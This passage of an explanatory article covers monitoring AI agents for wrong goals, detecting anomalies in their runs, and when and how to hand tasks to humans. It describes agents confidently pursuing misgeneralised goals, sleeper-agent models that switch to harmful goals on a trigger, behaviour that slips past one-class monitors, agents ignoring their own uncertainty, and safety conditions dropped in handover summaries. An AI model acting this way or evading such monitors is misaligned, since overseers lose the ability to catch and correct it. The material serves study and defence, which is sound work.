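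The general argument doesn't depend on this one agent. Let h(x) be an agent's features for observation x, and let x′ be the same observation without the coin. If training has taught the agent to ignore the coin, then h(x) = h(x′), and for any detector g that uses only these features

g(h(x)) = g(h(x′))

No detector, threshold or amount of normal data can separate the two cases. Adding up scores over many steps doesn't help either, because every score is the same with or without the coin.

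The invoice agent could have the same blind spot. Suppose every invoice from a listed supplier during training had a manager's approval. The agent might learn to pay listed suppliers and ignore the approval field. When a listed supplier then sends an unapproved invoice, the agent's features look normal and it pays with full confidence. A detector that reads the original record could flag the empty approval field.

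Reading the original input also has a drawback, because most of it is irrelevant. The raw-image version of Deep SVDD barely outperformed the action-based measures. Trinh and colleagues point out that a coin covers far fewer pixels than the background, the ground and the monsters, all of which vary between levels. A detector without knowledge of the task can't tell which variations matter.

Changing the training data addresses the cause. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for such levels. An adversarial program changes the training levels to increase the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that only runs right has high regret in levels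 where the coin is somewhere else, so the search favours those levels. The method reduced goal misgeneralisation, but it can only produce situations that its level generator is able to create.

### What the whole trajectory adds

A monitor that follows the entire run can also detect that the expected ending never comes. Baseline levels end when the agent reaches the far right, so a simple timer could raise an alarm if the agent has been there for some time and the level hasn't ended. The alarm would still come after the agent had passed the coin. In the invoice example even this signal is absent, because the agent pays the unapproved invoice, gets its confirmation from the bank and finishes in the usual ten steps.

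Until the agent reaches the wall, a detector that compared only the sequence of moves would score the correct run as more anomalous than the wrong one. The weak agent runs right and jumps over obstacles, as it did in every baseline run. An agent with the intended goal would pick up the coin and finish halfway through the level, which no baseline run does. The familiarity of a sequence therefore doesn't reliably show whether it serves the right goal. For the same reason, a one-class detector misses behaviour made to resemble the baseline.

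Sometimes the baseline doesn't determine which behaviour is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training runs are consistent with both. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in systems that learn from human labels. Even if every training label is correct, a system may learn to predict either the truth or what the human would say, and these differ only where the human would be wrong.

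A trajectory monitor is more likely to catch an agent that pursues a means to the goal instead of the goal itself. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agents tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. A monitor could flag the unusually long series of pickups even though each pickup was normal.

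Language-model agents can do something similar. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subgoals that take over a task through actions that may be "locally reasonable", such as when a checking agent keeps rejecting results that already meet the requirements. Menon and colleagues mention an agent that treats a thorough literature review as its purpose when the review was only a step in a research project. No single search would look unusual, but forty searches without a draft would differ from the baseline.

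Another way to use the trajectory is to ask which goal explains it best. Langosco and colleagues include this idea in their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. If τ is the trajectory and R a possible goal, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Suppose that at each of three steps, an agent that wants the coin would turn towards it with probability 0.9 and keep going right with probability 0.1, while an agent that wants to go right would keep going with probability 0.9. If the agent keeps going all three times, each step makes "go right" nine times more likely relative to "get the coin", or 729 times over the three steps. In the training levels, both goals lead to the same moves, so watching the agent there doesn't change their relative likelihood.

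This calculation can raise an alarm as the agent passes the coin, well before it reaches the wall. It requires a list of possible goals and a model of how an agent would pursue each one, so it is no longer pure novelty detection. Langosco and colleagues computed these probabilities only in a small grid world. One natural method for larger problems is to train agents on each possible goal and see how they behave, but they describe this as intractable in practice.

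Engineers can sometimes find a wrong goal before deployment by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of a decision-tree policy. The target was always in the top right corner of a grid, with lava in a fixed place. The tree solved this task, but its rules showed that the agent had not learned to seek the target in general. Language models are far too large to read in this way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict how an agent will behave in unfamiliar environments from its training history. It covers over 100 training procedures and tests each in more than 250 such environments.

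### A wider test of asking for help

The same four researchers who ran the CoinRun experiment extended it to 19 environments, including other video games, grid puzzles and a robot that manipulates objects. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting public benchmark, YRC-Bench, where YRC stands for "yield and request control". At every step, a coordination policy decides whether a novice or an expert acts. The novice has mastered the training tasks but is tested on changed ones, and it has never worked with the expert before. The journal version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this setting YRC-0.

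Choosing a threshold is hard when neither the expert nor the test tasks are available. Danesh and colleagues therefore tune it on the training tasks. They substitute a deliberately undertrained copy of the novice for the novice, and the real novice for the expert, then keep the threshold that works best for this pair.

None of the 23 methods the researchers compared won in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random was again among the strongest. Measures based on the novice's logits clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten environments, but the researchers ran Deep SVDD on its default settings, and tuning might have narrowed the gap.

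Better thresholds would not have helped much. Results barely improved in most environments when the researchers chose thresholds using the real test conditions, but improved substantially in ten of the 19 when they replaced the methods with policies trained on the test tasks. The main weakness was therefore the rules for asking for help, which only compare one score with one threshold.

Among the policies trained on the test tasks, those that received the raw observation did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that received only the novice's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to work alone does not seem to learn helpful information about its own uncertainty, at least not in a form that is easy to extract. This agrees with the CoinRun result and covers many more tasks.

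However, the benchmark's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels and leaves the coin's position alone, so it is not a larger test of goal misgeneralisation. A novice in a harder level mainly lacks skill, which may well show up as hesitation, whereas the weak agent in the original experiment was skilled and confident. The researchers also excluded environments where they could not make the rehearsal resemble the test, and all their experts were programs.

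### Evidence from language models

No published study appears to have repeated the coin experiment with a language-model agent, but related work suggests that language models retain more information about their tasks than the CoinRun agent did. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that an agent's internal activations contained a rough map of its surroundings, including the goal's approximate location. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, simple classifiers used the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model during simulated household tasks. The classifiers identified the type of task with 83 per cent balanced accuracy and predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. The AUROC remained at 0.939 or higher after information about the step number was removed.

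Those classifiers learned from runs with known outcomes, and a failed run need not involve a wrong goal. EleutherAI, a research group, ran a test closer to novelty detection. It used "quirky" models, which are trained to behave in one of two ways, called Alice and Bob. The detector had to tell the two behaviours apart without labelled examples of the unusual one. It learned from easy questions and reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on hard ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended this work to a wide range of internal features and scoring rules.

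Anthropic found similarly clear signals in "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to switch to a harmful goal when they saw a trigger. Classifiers fitted to pairs of generic answers, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, detected the switch with an AUROC above 0.99. Fitting the classifiers required no information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

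In both cases, training had rewarded the model for distinguishing the two situations, so its activations had to differ between them. But in the coin experiment, training gave the agent no reason to distinguish a coin at the wall from a coin elsewhere. A language model pretrained on a wide range of text before its office training may still represent an approval field that it has learned to disregard. No one has tested whether an unsupervised detector would pick that field out from everything else the model represents.

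## When should an agent stop and hand the task to a human?

An alarm raises the estimated chance that a run has gone wrong, but that alone is not enough to decide whether to hand over. A handover takes up someone's time, that person may not be able to fix the problem, and the damage may already have happened. Choosing at each step whether to stop the agent now or wait is an optimal-stopping problem. Waiting provides more evidence, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime.

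### One alarm before and after a payment

Suppose 2 per cent of the invoice agent's runs are off course by the time it has drafted a payment. A monitor raises an alarm on 70 per cent of those runs and on 5 per cent of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a run with an alarm is off course is

0.02 × 0.70 / (0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.014 / 0.063 ≈ 22 per cent.

Interrupting a clerk costs £20, and the clerk fixes the problem 80 per cent of the time. If p is the chance that the run is off course and S is the amount that a successful fix would save, the expected net benefit of a handover is

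0.8 × p × S − 20

which is positive when p is greater than 25/S. Before the payment goes out, £1,000 is at stake. Afterwards, the firm can recover only £100.

| Time of the alarm | Amount a fix would save | Handover pays if the chance exceeds | Net benefit at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | £1,000 | 2.5% | £158 |
| After the payment | £100 | 25% | −£2 |

The same alarm therefore justifies a handover before the payment but not after it. When the monitor raises no alarm, the chance that the run is off course falls to 0.6 per cent, and a handover isn't justified either before or after the payment. For payments above about £3,900, though, a handover would be justified even without an alarm, because the monitor misses 30 per cent of bad runs.

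### The benefit of intervening

The chance of failure was 22 per cent in both rows of the table, and only the benefit of acting on it differed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with experiments, use the term intervention advantage for this benefit, which they define as

A = E[U | intervene now, history so far] − E[U | continue, history so far]

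where U is the value of the final outcome. They give the example of an agent that opens the wrong file and one that emails the wrong recipient. Both may be equally likely to fail, but only the first mistake is easy to reverse.

Many systems compare the chance of failure with a fixed threshold. This approach goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that can decline to answer. Chow's rule is optimal when declining is the only alternative to answering and always carries the same penalty, because the benefit of declining then rises steadily with the risk of error. Lin and colleagues point out that this relation can fail for agents, since one risky run may need only a quick question while another can no longer be repaired.

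The benefit also depends on how likely the person who takes over is to fix the problem. If the clerk could fix only 10 per cent of such problems, the alarm before the payment would be worth £2 instead of £158. Even a very uncertain agent has little reason to interrupt the clerk with a case that the clerk would find just as hard.

Past handovers give a misleading estimate of the advantage. People tend to step in when a run already looks bad, so the runs they took over may have worse outcomes than the rest even if every intervention helped. Choosing at random which borderline alarms lead to a handover would give a fairer estimate, provided the stakes are low enough to let some of those runs continue. Lin and colleagues note that no standard methods or benchmarks exist yet for estimating the advantage.

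### When waiting is worthwhile

To decide when to stop, the operator has to compare a handover now with the best that could happen later. Let Vₜ(p) be the value of following the best rule from step t onwards:

Vₜ(p) = max{0.8 × p × Sₜ − 20, E[Vₜ₊₁(p′)]}

Here Sₜ is the amount a fix would still save at step t, and p′ is the updated chance after the next check. V is zero once the run is over, so never handing over is also an option.

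Suppose the monitor has raised an alarm and will check the run once more. The chance that the run is off course is now 22 per cent. If the second check has the same error rates as the first, and the two checks' errors are independent, a second alarm would raise that chance to 80 per cent and no alarm would lower it to 8 per cent.

After the payment, waiting for that check is better than handing over at once, which would lose £2. A second alarm has a 19 per cent chance of occurring and would make a handover worth £44, so waiting is worth about £8.60. Waiting stops being useful if the recoverable sum falls below about £31 in the meantime, for instance because the recipient is emptying the account.

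Before the payment, the second check doesn't change the decision. Even if it raises no alarm, the remaining 8 per cent is above the 2.5 per cent threshold, so the clerk should step in either way. If the next check comes only after the money has gone, waiting gives up a benefit of £158 for one of £8.60.

In practice, checks are rarely independent. An unusual but correct invoice can set off the same monitor twice, and the chance of a real problem after two alarms is then much lower than 80 per cent. A second check of a different kind, such as a phone call to the supplier, is more useful than repeating the first.

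### Deferring now or one step later

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) presents Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD), a method that learns such a rule from records of past decisions. At each step, SLTD decides whether a fixed machine policy or a human expert should act.

1. From the records, estimate how the environment responds to each action at each point in time. Because the data leave room for doubt, draw many plausible versions of the environment instead of one.
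2. Working backwards from the last step, compute the expected total reward in each version if the machine acts now and if the expert acts now. In both cases, later steps follow the rule already worked out for them.
3. Defer to the expert if doing so is better by more than a cost c in a large enough share τ of the versions:

P(V_machine now < V_expert now − c) > τ

SLTD compares deferring now with waiting at least one step, and both options allow for deferral at later steps. The resulting rule defers before trouble starts. In a synthetic test with eight states, one state carried a penalty, and the machine made poor choices in three states that led up to it. SLTD deferred in those three states, although their immediate rewards were good. A variant that considered only the immediate reward deferred too late, once it had reached the penalty state.

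The researchers also used a diabetes simulator and treatment records from 32,960 people with HIV. The table compares SLTD with the better of two earlier methods that look only at immediate results. Higher values are better, and the scales differ between tests.

| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | Better earlier method | SLTD | How often SLTD deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −1.8 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 51% |
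| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV, first case study | 5.8 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV, second case study | 3.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 46% |

SLTD scored higher than the expert alone in all four tests, although the margins of error overlap in the first HIV study. Looking ahead made little difference in the diabetes simulator, where the variant that considered only immediate rewards scored 36.8. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the short delay between treatment and effect.

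These figures exclude the penalty for deferring and use the best settings the researchers found for each method. The "expert" in every test was a fixed policy, so no human had to take over a case. SLTD also needs a model of how the environment responds to each action. Building one is feasible for 13 levels of blood glucose, but much harder for an office agent whose situation consists of emails and documents.

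SLTD passes control for one step at a time and charges the same cost for each. A person who takes over six separate steps has to get to know the case six times. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, therefore charge separately for human control and for each change of control:

total cost = Σ [cost of the action + cost of who is in control + cost of switching]

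If human control costs £2 per step and each switch costs £5, six consecutive human steps cost £22, including the switches into and out of human control. The same six steps split into three separate pairs cost £42. The algorithm learns the best switching pattern over many episodes by assuming that uncertain options are as good as the evidence so far allows, and trying them. It was tested in a driving simulator, where crashes cause no real harm.

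### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Learning by trial and error is unacceptable when a single mistake can be irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked whether an agent can learn safely by consulting a mentor instead. In their model, the agent meets a new situation xₜ at each of T steps and either acts or asks for help. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they consider right, though their judgment need not be perfect.

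Each action has a probability μₜ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The product matters because small risks build up over a long run. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus its own:

R = Π μₜ(mentor's action) − Π μₜ(agent's action)

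The central assumption, local generalisation, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for some constant L and any two situations x and x′

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

In words, using the mentor's action from a nearby situation is almost as safe as using the one for the current situation.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on an ever smaller share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a tiny risk of catastrophe, and over a long enough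 run these risks make a catastrophe almost certain.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. (Depending on how situations arise, "simple enough" means that one of two measures of complexity, the Littlestone or the VC dimension, is finite.) The algorithm has two parts:

- It keeps a weighted set of candidate rules and asks the mentor at random moments to find out which candidates are wrong. This limits the number of mistakes.
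- Before acting, it looks for the closest stored situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If even that one is too far away, it asks. This limits the harm from each mistake.

The distance test is a form of novelty detection, as the researchers point out, but it is stricter than asking whether the situation is familiar. Suppose the clerk has returned many invoices like the current one and paid none. An agent about to pay this invoice should ask, even though the invoice is familiar, because it has no example of paying a similar one. The random questions have a parallel in the coin experiment, where asking at random did better than asking when the agent was unsure.

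With both parts, the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as T grows. For situations described by n numbers, the bound on regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The second bound shrinks very slowly when n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps reduce it to 10 per cent of its starting value if n is 1, but only to 72 per cent if n is 10. These are upper limits, so an agent might need fewer questions in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that the mentor will get few questions when n is large.

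Local generalisation is also a strong assumption for office work. A fraudulent invoice may differ from a genuine one only in a few digits of the account number. An ordinary text embedding would place the two close together, although only the genuine one is safe to pay. The distance measure has to reflect the differences that affect safety, and the coin experiment showed that an agent's own features may omit them.

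The theory also does not count the harm of an action that leads the agent somewhere the mentor would never have gone, because it compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of situations. Plaut and colleagues left that case as an open problem in 2024. They asked for an algorithm that works when some actions are irreversible and the agent has only one attempt, and that earns high reward while asking the mentor for help less and less often.

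### Searching, asking or getting on with other work

Sometimes an agent knows exactly what information it lacks, such as the project code for an invoice. It can search old records for the code, ask the clerk, or do other parts of the task first. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) worked out the best choice in a model where the person is available only some of the time and the agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer before the person replies.

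Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If they contain it with probability p, and a search then finds it with probability α, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

For an agent with nothing else to do, the best policy has two thresholds on k. The first is the number of failures after which the agent should ask. The second is the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. Until then, another search is worthwhile if

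q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where c is the cost of a search, η the cost of the person's time to answer, w the cost of each period of delay, and a the chance that the person is available in a period. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods.

In the researchers' example, p is 0.6, α and a are 0.5, w and η are 1, and c is 0.1. The agent should keep searching after it has asked until five searches have failed. It should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting the human is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60.

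Wang and colleagues prove that an agent should sometimes ask its question without delay even when it has plenty of other work. The table gives the expected total cost when each period of delay, each notification and each answer costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, the records have a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, and one search is enough to find out whether they do.

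| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if no one is available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work would be idle while it waited for an answer, so it may as well search first. An agent with other work can do that work while the person answers, but searching would delay it. Asking at once raises the chance that the person has to answer (from 50 to 75 per cent), but it is still better overall. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

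The best order also depends on which other tasks are waiting. In one example, the person should help with an urgent task whose answer is probably in the records before a less urgent task whose answer probably isn't. But if a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the less urgent task should go first, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find the answer itself, leaving the person free for the third. No fixed priority score for each task can produce both decisions. The researchers' policy, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other, cost 18 to 31 per cent less on average than three common rules in 864 synthetic cases.

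For the invoice agent, this means that the £20 cost of an interruption rises when other agents are waiting for the same clerk, and the threshold for a handover should rise with it. However, the model assumes that answers are always correct and that the agent can identify what it is missing. It does not cover an agent that is off course with no sign of this in its reasoning.

### Who should decide

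The agent is well placed to notice a missing project code because it is filling in the form. Its judgement of whether the whole run will succeed is less useful. Lin and colleagues tested the confidence that agents stated during their runs, using four models in three experiments with up to 50 steps. The stated confidence did not predict success consistently better than a baseline that used only the step number.

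Failing runs are often longer, as they were in Naagarajan and Streif's data, so the step number can be a strong predictor of failure. Any trigger based on confidence should therefore predict failure better than a step counter before an operator relies on it. Lin and colleagues found overconfidence that appeared only at later stages of the runs and was not visible in averages over all points.

Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step is also an unreliable way to estimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. Suppose a run has two steps, and the agent correctly gives each a 1/2 chance of success. The product is 1/4. But if both steps depend on the same fact, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance that both succeed is 1/2. If one succeeds exactly when the other fails, the chance is zero. In simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that successful steps tended to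 occur together, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated how often runs stayed free of errors.

An agent may also fail to act on its own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark in which robots carried on despite uncertainty about what they perceived or could physically do. They suggest that a model may produce a useful warning that doesn't affect its policy. An agent with the wrong goal may not be uncertain at all.

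These are good reasons to let an outside monitor stop the agent, and to let the agent request help but not overrule the monitor. The monitor can also use information the agent lacks, such as the length of the clerk's queue. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues also use a separate policy to decide when to switch control, based on observations of how both the human and the machine act.

A weak signal from the agent can still be worth using if the stakes are high. A signal's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in bad runs than in good ones. The monitor's alarm has a ratio of 70/5, or 14. Before the £1,000 payment, a signal used alone needs a ratio of only 1.3 to justify a handover. If the monitor has already checked the run and raised no alarm, the agent's request needs a ratio of about 4. After the payment, a signal used alone needs a ratio of more than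 16, so even the monitor's alarm isn't strong enough. Each extra trigger also adds false alarms.

### Responses short of a handover

A handover is the most expensive response, and a cheaper one may have a larger net benefit. Suppose that asking the clerk a single question costs £3 and fixes the problem in 30 per cent of bad runs. After the payment, when a handover would lose £2, the question would gain about £4. The best response now depends on the chance that the run is off course:

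| | Continue | Ask a question | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | Below 1% | 1% to 3.4% | Above 3.4% |
| After the payment | Below 10% | 10% to 34% | Above 34% |

**Asking a question** works best when the agent lacks information that the person has. Lin and colleagues distinguish an ambiguous request, which the user can clear up, from a gap in the agent's knowledge, which may call for a search or an expert. They also describe a method that picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intention, and asks it only if that reduction justifies interrupting the user. A question is less likely to help if the agent has misunderstood the task, because the misunderstanding also affects what the agent asks.

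*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a household robot that could ask a limited number of questions about what a person intended or needed. The robot's score was its accuracy divided by one plus the average number of questions per step. An accuracy of 80 per cent with a question at every second step therefore scores 0.53, which is worse than the 0.60 for 60 per cent accuracy with no questions. Robots that could ask questions had higher accuracy and higher scores than robots that could not, but the people were simulated. The score also applies the same penalty to every question, however serious the mistake it prevents.

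**Slowing down** means postponing the risky step, for example by holding the payment until the evening. This keeps the £1,000 recoverable while more evidence arrives or the clerk returns from lunch. A delay does little harm if the invoice is due next week, but it may be impossible for a robot holding a full pan.

**Restricting permissions** also keeps damage reversible. The agent might still read documents and draft payments but be unable to send the payments. An operator can set these limits before the run starts, based on how much harm each type of action could do. Lin and colleagues argue that these coarse limits can cap the worst-case harm even when confidence estimates for individual steps are wrong. The disadvantage is that good runs also have to wait for approval.

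**Rolling back** returns the agent to an earlier state so it can try again, as in Dubey's repair tests. It takes no human time, so it is a sensible first response to a mistake that can still be undone, such as a faulty draft. The exception is when the second attempt would start from the same document that misled the first.

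## What happens when a human takes over in the middle of a task?

A handover gives a person a half-finished task that they have not been following. Even a correct alarm is of little use unless the system stops the agent without causing new damage and the person then understands the situation well enough to act.

### Stopping cleanly

Killing the agent's process is the quickest way to stop it, but it may leave a record half changed or a payment in an unknown state. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, which gives the user direct control of the task. Both need rules for actions in progress, such as whether to abort at once or finish the current step, and a safe way to roll back. For the invoice agent, a clean stop could have five stages.

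1. Block new side effects. The monitor refuses every call that would change something outside the agent, such as a payment, an email or an edit, but still allows look-ups. It also cancels scheduled actions, because a payment scheduled for 6 p.m. will go out even if the agent has stopped.
2. Settle the operation in progress. If the agent has sent a payment request and received no reply, the money may or may not have moved. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice, so the system looks up the payment by its reference number and treats it as unknown until the bank answers.
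3. Finish or undo half-completed work. If the agent has marked the invoice as paid but never sent the money, the system removes the mark.
4. Save a checkpoint with the instruction, the log, the drafts and the list of open operations.
5. Tell the clerk what has happened and what to decide.

An automatic undo can reverse too much. In the altered-account run, restoring the old account number would make the supplier's record look normal again and hide the most important clue. It would also be a mistake if the supplier really had changed banks. The system should lock the record as it is and let the clerk decide whether to restore the old number.

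Before the agent resumes from the checkpoint, it has to read the records again, because the clerk may have paid the invoice by hand in the meantime. A CUSUM total that has crossed its threshold will often still be above it at the next step, so the alarm will repeat unless someone resets the total.

### The handover note

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes giving the person the original request, the full log, any partial results and the state of the task at the moment of failure. A summary adds what the agent was trying to do and which trigger fired. A busy clerk needs the summary first. If the monitor stopped the altered-account run just before the payment, the note might look like this:

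| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Check this morning's invoice from the paper supplier and pay it if it is correct. |
| Done | Invoice, order and delivery note agree: 40 boxes, £1,180. Account number in the supplier's record changed at step 6. Payment to the new account drafted at step 8. |
| Not done | The payment has not gone out. |
| Cannot be undone | Nothing yet. A payment would be hard to recover. |
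| Reason for the alarm | In 29 of 31 past runs that changed an account number, the agent had first opened a message from the supplier about it. In this run it opened none. About one alarm in five is a real problem. |
| Decision | Has the supplier changed banks? Ring the number in the contract, not the one on the invoice. Then release or delete the draft. Payment is due on Friday. |

The facts in the note should come from the log, because an agent that has misread the situation will repeat the mistake in its own account. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, similarly prompts the new agent to treat its predecessor's notes as history, not as ground truth.

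Summaries can also weaken a rule. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied handovers in which the first agent had correctly found an unmet safety condition. The condition remained a requirement every time the next agent received it directly. When it arrived in a compressed summary or as part of a new plan, it repeatedly became a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and ignore. The experiments did not involve people, but the remedy would suit them too. The payment would stay locked until someone confirmed the account, however the note was worded.

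The note should not imply that something is wrong, since most alarms are false. *LEASH* (2026) uses neutral wording when a stronger agent takes over computer tasks from a weaker one. It prompts the stronger agent to identify the current state of the task and judge whether the present approach can still succeed, and it explicitly allows the agent to carry on as before. In one case, the weaker agent kept opening, inspecting and closing something. The stronger agent took over at step 8, switched to a different method and finished the job.

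### Explaining an alarm that no single step caused

A single odd input, such as an invoice in Portuguese, is easy to explain because the clerk can look at it. A trajectory alarm may have no such item. In the XOR example, changing any one of the three bits would make the run normal again, so no single bit is to blame. With CUSUM, six slightly high scores can raise the alarm at the sixth, although the sixth is no stranger than the others. If the note mentioned only the latest step, the clerk would look in the wrong place.

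The running sum does help estimate where the trouble began, which is usually taken to be the step after the sum was last zero. In the earlier example, with five quiet steps followed by high scores, the alarm came at step 11, but the sum was last zero after step 5, so the estimate correctly places the onset at step 6.

Comparing the run with similar normal runs can then show what is different, as in the note above. This works well when the score uses features that people understand, such as tool names. It may fail when the score comes from an embedding, because the runs can differ in hundreds of numbers that a clerk can't interpret.

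### What happens to people who watch automation

Aviation and driving researchers have long studied people who must suddenly take control. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and examined what happened when it failed. Operators who understood the situation less well were slower to decide what to do. How much control they had kept made a large difference, and the researchers attributed the problem mainly to operators shifting from active to passive information processing.

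Being "out of the loop" has been described as losing one or more levels of situation awareness, which *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* lists as perception, comprehension and projection. A clerk might not notice the new account number, might notice it but not realise that it redirects the payment, or might realise this but not foresee that the money will be hard to recover.

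Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but weakened situation awareness and recovery from failures. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this an automation conundrum, because operators become less likely to be able to take over when they have to as a system becomes more reliable.

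### How long a takeover takes

The most precise figures come from automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a request to take over or a critical event. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

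| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the driver has to act | +1.35 s |
| Driver is using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request includes sound, instead of being only visual | −1.41 s (five or fewer studies) |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s (five or fewer studies) |

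Drivers with more time tend to use it, for example to check their mirrors, so a slower takeover isn't necessarily a worse one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that outcomes improve when drivers get somewhat more time than they need, but worsen when they get too much. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The paper proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer.

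The takeover times measured in driving studies don't apply to office software, because a car keeps moving while its driver reacts, but a draft payment can wait until the clerk is ready. A driver can also see most of what matters by looking at the road, while the clerk needs to know what the agent did at step 6, which is no longer on screen unless the system shows it. The driving studies also measure only the time until the first action, which for a clerk could be clicking "approve" before reading anything.

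Other findings probably carry over too, although driving studies can't prove it. People take longer to respond when they are busy with something else, and practice helps, so a firm could rehearse handovers. Some takeovers are also much slower than the rest, so the average is a poor guide to how long the system should wait. Suppose the times clerks take to resolve a handover follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed times, with a mean and standard deviation of 20 minutes. If the system holds a payment for 20 minutes, 34 per cent of handovers will still be unresolved. After 40 minutes, 11 per cent will be, and the system would have to wait 56 minutes to cover 95 per cent. If a handover is still unresolved when the time runs out, the safe default is to keep the payment on hold.

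### Approval without reading

People also stop reading requests when they get too many of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

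Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 per cent.

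Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, which may have made them less careful than ordinary users. But the number of requests seems to be only part of the problem. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval and 3 per cent of individual requests. People may reject plans more often because plans involve matters of taste, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention to meaningful questions than to routine ones. Asking in a handover note whether the supplier has changed banks is more like presenting a plan than requesting permission to run a command.

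### When the expert gets tired

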